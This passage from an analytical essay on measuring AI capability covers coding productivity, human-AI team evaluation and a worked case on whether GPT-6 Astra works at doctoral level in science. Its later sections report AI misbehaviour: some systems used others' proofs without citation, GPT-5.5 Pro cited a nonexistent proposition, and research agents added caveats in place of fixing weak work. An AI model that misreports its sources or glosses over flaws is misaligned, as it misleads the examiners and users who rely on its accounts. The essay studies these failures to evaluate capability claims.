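| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

So 180% more commits came with only 30% more releases. Besides writing code, people have to decide what to build, review and test the changes, and prepare the new version. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the release still takes about 74 hours, so the team can produce only about 35% more releases.

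Demirer and colleagues use a formula in which extra code can partly make up for scarce human effort. They estimate that it does so poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If C is the amount of code, H the amount of human effort at the next stage, and both have equal weight (chosen here only for illustration), the output of that stage is

(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With H fixed at 1, raising C from 1 to 2.8 increases output by 24%, and no further increase in C can raise the gain above 26%. A much better coding model might therefore hardly change the number of releases, which makes releases a poor measure of how well a model codes.

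The gap between commits and releases may also have other causes. Code written today may not ship for months, as Quartz points out, and each release may now contain more. The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use. The study by He and colleagues covers a company's private code, but it doesn't track what happens after the pull request.

More releases don't guarantee more use. Demirer and colleagues found a broad rise in new apps across four marketplaces, but no rise in total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take time to find an audience, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

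### What results in use can show about the model

Weak results in use may be due to a poor interface, users who lack practice, or an organisation that is slow to change, rather than a weak model. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months. Practice may explain much of this, but the models improved during the same months, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

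The answer format that testers require can also lower a model's score. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some of these errors may come from making the product choose from a fixed list of options. In a small check reported in that paper, a clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. But the answers weren't sampled at random, and they came from the underlying models instead of ChatGPT Health, so the check casts some doubt on the earlier result but doesn't disprove it.

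Strong results in use can be just as misleading, because people choose tasks that suit the model, notice its errors and finish what it can't. By April 2026, about 90% of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company had a label attributing them to AI, but this doesn't mean AI could have done 90% of the developers' work without them.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes a study that would help separate these contributions. Participants would fix real software problems under four conditions, shown here with invented results.

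| Condition | Problems solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Developer alone | 60 |
| Model alone | 50 |
| Model works first, developer steps in later | 70 |
| Developer and model work together throughout | 78 |

In this example, the developer and the model together solve 78 problems, 18 more than the developer alone and 28 more than the model alone. A company that advertised 78 as the model's level would be claiming credit for the developer's work, and a critic who cited only the gain of 18 would overlook that the model solves 50 by itself.

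The four conditions don't show how much a better model would help. To measure that, a company could randomly give some teams an older model and others a newer one during the same months, with the same interface, training and review process, and count finished products as well as code. Any consistent difference would come from the model. An equivalent medical trial could give patients one of two models through the same interface and have a third group chat with a doctor.

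Kulveit and colleagues also argue that researchers should put much more weight on people and AI working together. They believe benchmarks influence what developers build, so testing models against people encourages systems that replace workers. Such tests also give little credit for asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty, which is what the GPT-4o user with the headache needed. The paper cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which improving a system's own accuracy could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

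Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests with people are slow and expensive, and that results vary with participants' skill at using AI. They suggest reserving full trials for systems close to release. Simulated users could help earlier, though they probably don't reproduce the tiredness, biases and variety of real ones.

Their case is strong for decisions about deployment. A health service should prefer the chatbot that helps patients make better decisions, even if another scores higher when tested alone. But the score of a person and a model working together can't replace the model's own score as evidence that the model has reached a human level, because it also depends on the person's ability. Kulveit and colleagues would still keep tests of models alone, which they consider essential in cases such as self-driving cars.

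## A worked case of doctoral level in science

The claim that a current AI model is "at PhD level in science" can mean that it answers hard science questions as well as people with doctorates, that it understands current research as well as they do, or that its own research would earn a doctorate. The table gives the five parts of a testable claim for each meaning. It uses GPT-6 Astra as the system because several groups outside OpenAI have tested it.

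| Part | Answers expert questions | Understands current research | Does original research |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and harness | One dated version of GPT-6 Astra, no tools | The same version, with the papers but no web search | The same version in a general-purpose harness, with web search and computing |
| Reference group | People with a doctorate in the subject of the question | Doctoral students taking an oral exam in the field | People who have just earned a doctorate in the field |
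| Target tasks | New closed-ended questions in biology, chemistry and physics | Recent, well-presented papers and talks | Projects that run from the choice of a question to a finished paper |
| Conditions | Same time limit for both, one attempt | Same papers in advance, same examiners | Normal supervision, with every intervention recorded |
| Quality and success rate | At least the median expert's score | A pass rate at least as high as the students' | Examiners accept the work as often as they accept theses |

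None of the evidence below matches a column exactly. It also comes from several systems, including older models and one that OpenAI hasn't released, so much of it is only indirect evidence about Astra.

### Answering expert questions

GPQA is a set of four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Other experts in the same field then tried them, as did skilled people from outside the field with unrestricted web access. On the full set, the experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%, according to LabIndex. Blind guessing would give 25%. The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting answers that were clearly slips in retrospect.

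Most developers report scores on the Diamond subset, which includes a question only if the experts got it right and, according to Vals AI, at most one of three non-experts did. Artificial Analysis lists the human scores on Diamond as 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but those figures are for the full set. Both scores would be different on Diamond because its questions were chosen by how people answered them.

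An invented example shows how much. Suppose that experts have a 90% chance of answering half of the questions and a 40% chance of answering the other half, so they average 65%. If the designers keep only questions that two experts both got right, they keep 81% of the easier half and 16% of the harder half. A new panel of equally good experts would then score

(0.81 × 90% + 0.16 × 40%) / (0.81 + 0.16) ≈ 82%

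on the questions that remain. The two original experts would score 100%, because the designers used their answers to pick the questions. The filter on non-experts works in the opposite direction. If three non-experts each have a 34% chance on every question, and the designers drop the questions that two or more of them got right, the same three people will average only 20% on the rest. They would seem to do worse than guessing, although they know as much as before.

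LabIndex reports that the expert validators scored 81.3% on Diamond. They would have scored 100% if the designers had kept only questions that every validator answered correctly, so the designers presumably kept some that an expert got wrong. The 69.7% scored by other experts is probably the better baseline.

Astra answered 190 of the 198 questions correctly. Its score of 96.0%, with a margin of about 3 points either way, is above all of these human figures. It may also be close to the highest meaningful score. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. If so, a model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest would average 94%.

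The 96% is OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI reran Diamond on the best models from eight developers from 2023 to 2025 and found no significant differences from the developers' reported scores. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. This makes an inflated figure for Astra unlikely, but a rerun wouldn't reveal contamination, because contamination raises both scores equally.

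Contamination is the main reason to doubt the result, because the questions have been public for years. But it would have to account for 15 to 26 points of Astra's score to bring the model down to the experts' level. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored between 79% and 95% on corrected physics benchmarks, including one with secret answers. The evidence therefore supports the claim that current models answer closed-ended science questions better than people with doctorates in the subject, though answering such questions is only one part of what a doctorate certifies.

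### Understanding current research

A month after Altman's remark about GPT-5, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed a more demanding meaning of PhD-level intelligence in *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (Computational Complexity, 2025). He defined it as the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many doctoral programmes have an oral exam on papers that candidates have read beforehand, and Fortnow would expect a PhD-level model to pass such an exam.

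Fortnow tried this informally with GPT-5 on two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network. One paper showed that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it isn't, so a good answer has to explain how both can be right. He found GPT-5's answers a little too technical but thought it would probably have passed. He added that a good student might work harder to understand a paper intuitively and later extend it.

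A reader replied that oral exams test understanding in people because people can't remember a lot of material without understanding it. A model may be able to, so measurement invariance could fail here too. One way to address this is to have the model apply a paper's ideas to a problem the paper doesn't cover.

In June 2026, First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, happened to include such a problem (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Richard Schwartz of Brown University had proved that a Möbius band made from a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he posed a version in which the band consists of triangles that change shape, so his theorem did not apply directly. He wrote beforehand that an AI would have to find its own proof, or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand it and translate it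 into the new setting. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to manage this fairly quickly.

Three of the four AI systems solved the problem by translating his proof. This seems better evidence of understanding than correct answers in an oral exam. But GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the three, failed badly on a different problem. Its answer derived the required result from Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper, which contains no such statement.

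Criticising papers is another part of understanding them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write two papers and compared the agents' reviews of their own work with reviews by human experts. They found a corresponding point in the AI reviews for each of the experts' eight main criticisms. For example, an expert called one paper's conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed experiments, and the AI reviewer noted that six failed statistics don't rule out a seventh. However, the agents mixed such points in with many minor ones and treated them all as about equally important.

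It is also unclear whether the AI reviewer could recognise good work. It rejected every draft it saw, and both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues could test this by giving the reviewer the human authors' papers on the same questions. They also list *CORE-Bench*, in which systems reproduce published studies using the original code and data, but a system could do that with much less understanding than Fortnow has in mind.

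Leading models probably meet Fortnow's criterion for many papers in mathematics and computer science. The best argument against this is that they are unreliable. Examiners would worry more about a student who cited a nonexistent theorem than about one who admitted to being lost. No doctoral students took these tests, so the closest thing to a human baseline is Schwartz's expectation about a good graduate student. A department could provide a real baseline by including a model in its next round of oral exams and having every candidate answer in writing, so that the examiners don't know which one is the model.

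### Solving problems that someone else has chosen

Research involves choosing a problem, solving it and judging whether the result is correct, new and worth having. Nearly all the impressive evidence is about solving problems, and nearly all of it comes from mathematics.

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but those problems have known answers and there is no human score to compare it with. First Proof is closer to research. Its problems arose in mathematicians' own work, and each had a proof of at most eight pages that nobody had made public. The contributors first tried the problems on several leading models, which solved none of the final ten. Four AI systems, GPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams, then had 24 hours to work on the problems without human help. Two or three expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it.

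For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On a problem about random processes that had taken a group of specialists four to five weeks, one system found a correct proof using a new approach. No system got far on a geometry problem that had taken its author roughly three full days of work, spread over about two weeks. In these two cases, the time people needed was a poor guide to how hard the problems were for AI.

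First Proof ran another round in October 2026 with ten new problems. Astra solved seven on its own for a total of $36 (First Proof, 2026), and ProofCouncil, a harness that relies mainly on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. In June, with GPT-5.5 Pro in Astra's place, the model alone solved five and ProofCouncil solved seven. The difference between the two rounds could be luck, because seven out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

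Whether this is doctoral level depends on the comparison. Nature reported that the systems in the June round fell short of top mathematicians, which is a much higher standard. One contributor wrote that proving his result would be a good marker for a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student in the subfield, who might need two or three weeks. Few doctoral students could solve seven problems from ten different fields in a day, and most would never try, because a doctorate requires depth in one field.

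The problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) are harder, because nobody had solved them when the benchmark began. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He chose only conjectures whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it. A model gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems, and Astra solved two of the conjectures (3%).

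This low score isn't evidence that Astra is below doctoral level, because the benchmark includes only problems that people had failed to solve. People therefore started with a score of zero. Supervisors usually steer doctoral students towards problems that look solvable. Two results of this quality could make up a large part of a thesis. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems.

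Many of those solutions came from OpenAI, which published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family settles one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems, most of which had been open. One paper proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said it would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", as Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*.

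The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. A Lean proof can establish that a result is true, but not how much help the model had. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't released the model or the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can replicate them.

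On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

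Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered the search towards certain ideas, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), so the proof can't be credited to Claude alone. But excellent mathematicians had tried for 167 years without such a tool, so Claude was probably the main reason this attempt succeeded. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

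The evidence supports a claim of at least doctoral level at solving chosen problems in mathematics, and the best results are far beyond what any university requires for a doctorate. However, those results come from an unreleased model and a project guided by an expert, and the controlled tests of a model that customers can use cover few problems. These limits are a good reason not to expect Astra to solve a particular open problem, but they don't weaken the claim much, since doctoral students also fail at most open problems.

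### Choosing what to study and judging the result

First Proof considers finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but it offers no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it. The person or company running the model chose the problems in all the mathematical results above.

The referees in June also noticed that AI solutions often gave great detail on routine steps and little on the hardest ones. This makes the solutions slow to check, which Harvard FAS describes as one of the round's main findings. If a proof is written in Lean, the software can check the steps. But SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

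AI systems have repeatedly failed to credit the work they use. Two of the systems that solved Schwartz's problem reused his labels without citing his paper, and Abouzaid and colleagues write that a person who did this would be accused of plagiarism. Of ten results by Astra that OpenAI announced in August, two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, according to experts interviewed by Scientific American. In the October round of First Proof, the referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, but in seven of ProofCouncil's. A doctoral thesis has to show which ideas are the candidate's own, so examiners could reject correct work for inadequate citation. This may be one of the easier faults to fix, however, since ProofCouncil did better.

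Kirgis and colleagues tested more of the research process, in AI instead of mathematics. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

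They gave the two papers 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty machines, and had begun with ideas much like the authors' own. But they dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way.

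Six days is very little time for a project that took the authors months. No doctoral student attempted it under the same limits, and many students' papers would probably have been rejected too. But lack of time or money doesn't seem to explain the failures, because both agents finished early and spent less than half of their budget for model use. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. That could lower a score by a point or so, but it is unlikely to reduce a good paper's score to 1.

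There is some evidence on the other side. Kirgis and colleagues mention AI Scientist-v2, which submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, one of which scored high enough for acceptance. But conference review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes.

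The claim that a model can carry out a whole research project at doctoral level therefore has little support. Two projects are too few to rule it out, and Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's best model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones. Anyone who expects those models to succeed can point out that the agents already did the parts where most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to fail. Nine of the 11 who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

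None of these studies involved a laboratory. The trial with laboratory novices measured how much models helped beginners, not whether models could do doctoral-level work themselves. A mathematician can check a Lean proof with a computer, and an AI researcher can run another experiment overnight, but a chemist may wait weeks to learn that a reaction doesn't work and then has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the sample was dirty. Success in mathematics is weak evidence about laboratory science, where the agents' tendency to draw large conclusions from small tests would be at least as harmful.

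| Version of the claim | Best evidence | Weakest link | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers expert questions | Astra's 96% on GPQA Diamond, against 69.7% for experts | The questions are public, and the experts took them separately | Supported for closed-ended questions |
| Understands current research | Three systems adapted Schwartz's proof to a new problem | No doctoral students took the same test, and models sometimes invent theorems | Probable in mathematics and computer science, but not established |
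| Solves chosen problems in mathematics | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Astra's seven out of ten in First Proof | An expert guided the first, and the second has few problems | Supported, with the best results far above doctoral level |
| Carries out a whole research project | The agents' complete engineering work in Kirgis and colleagues' study | Poor judgement about what to try and what the results showed, in only two projects with older models | Not supported so far |
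| Does original laboratory research | None of the studies above | Nobody tested it in these studies | Unknown |
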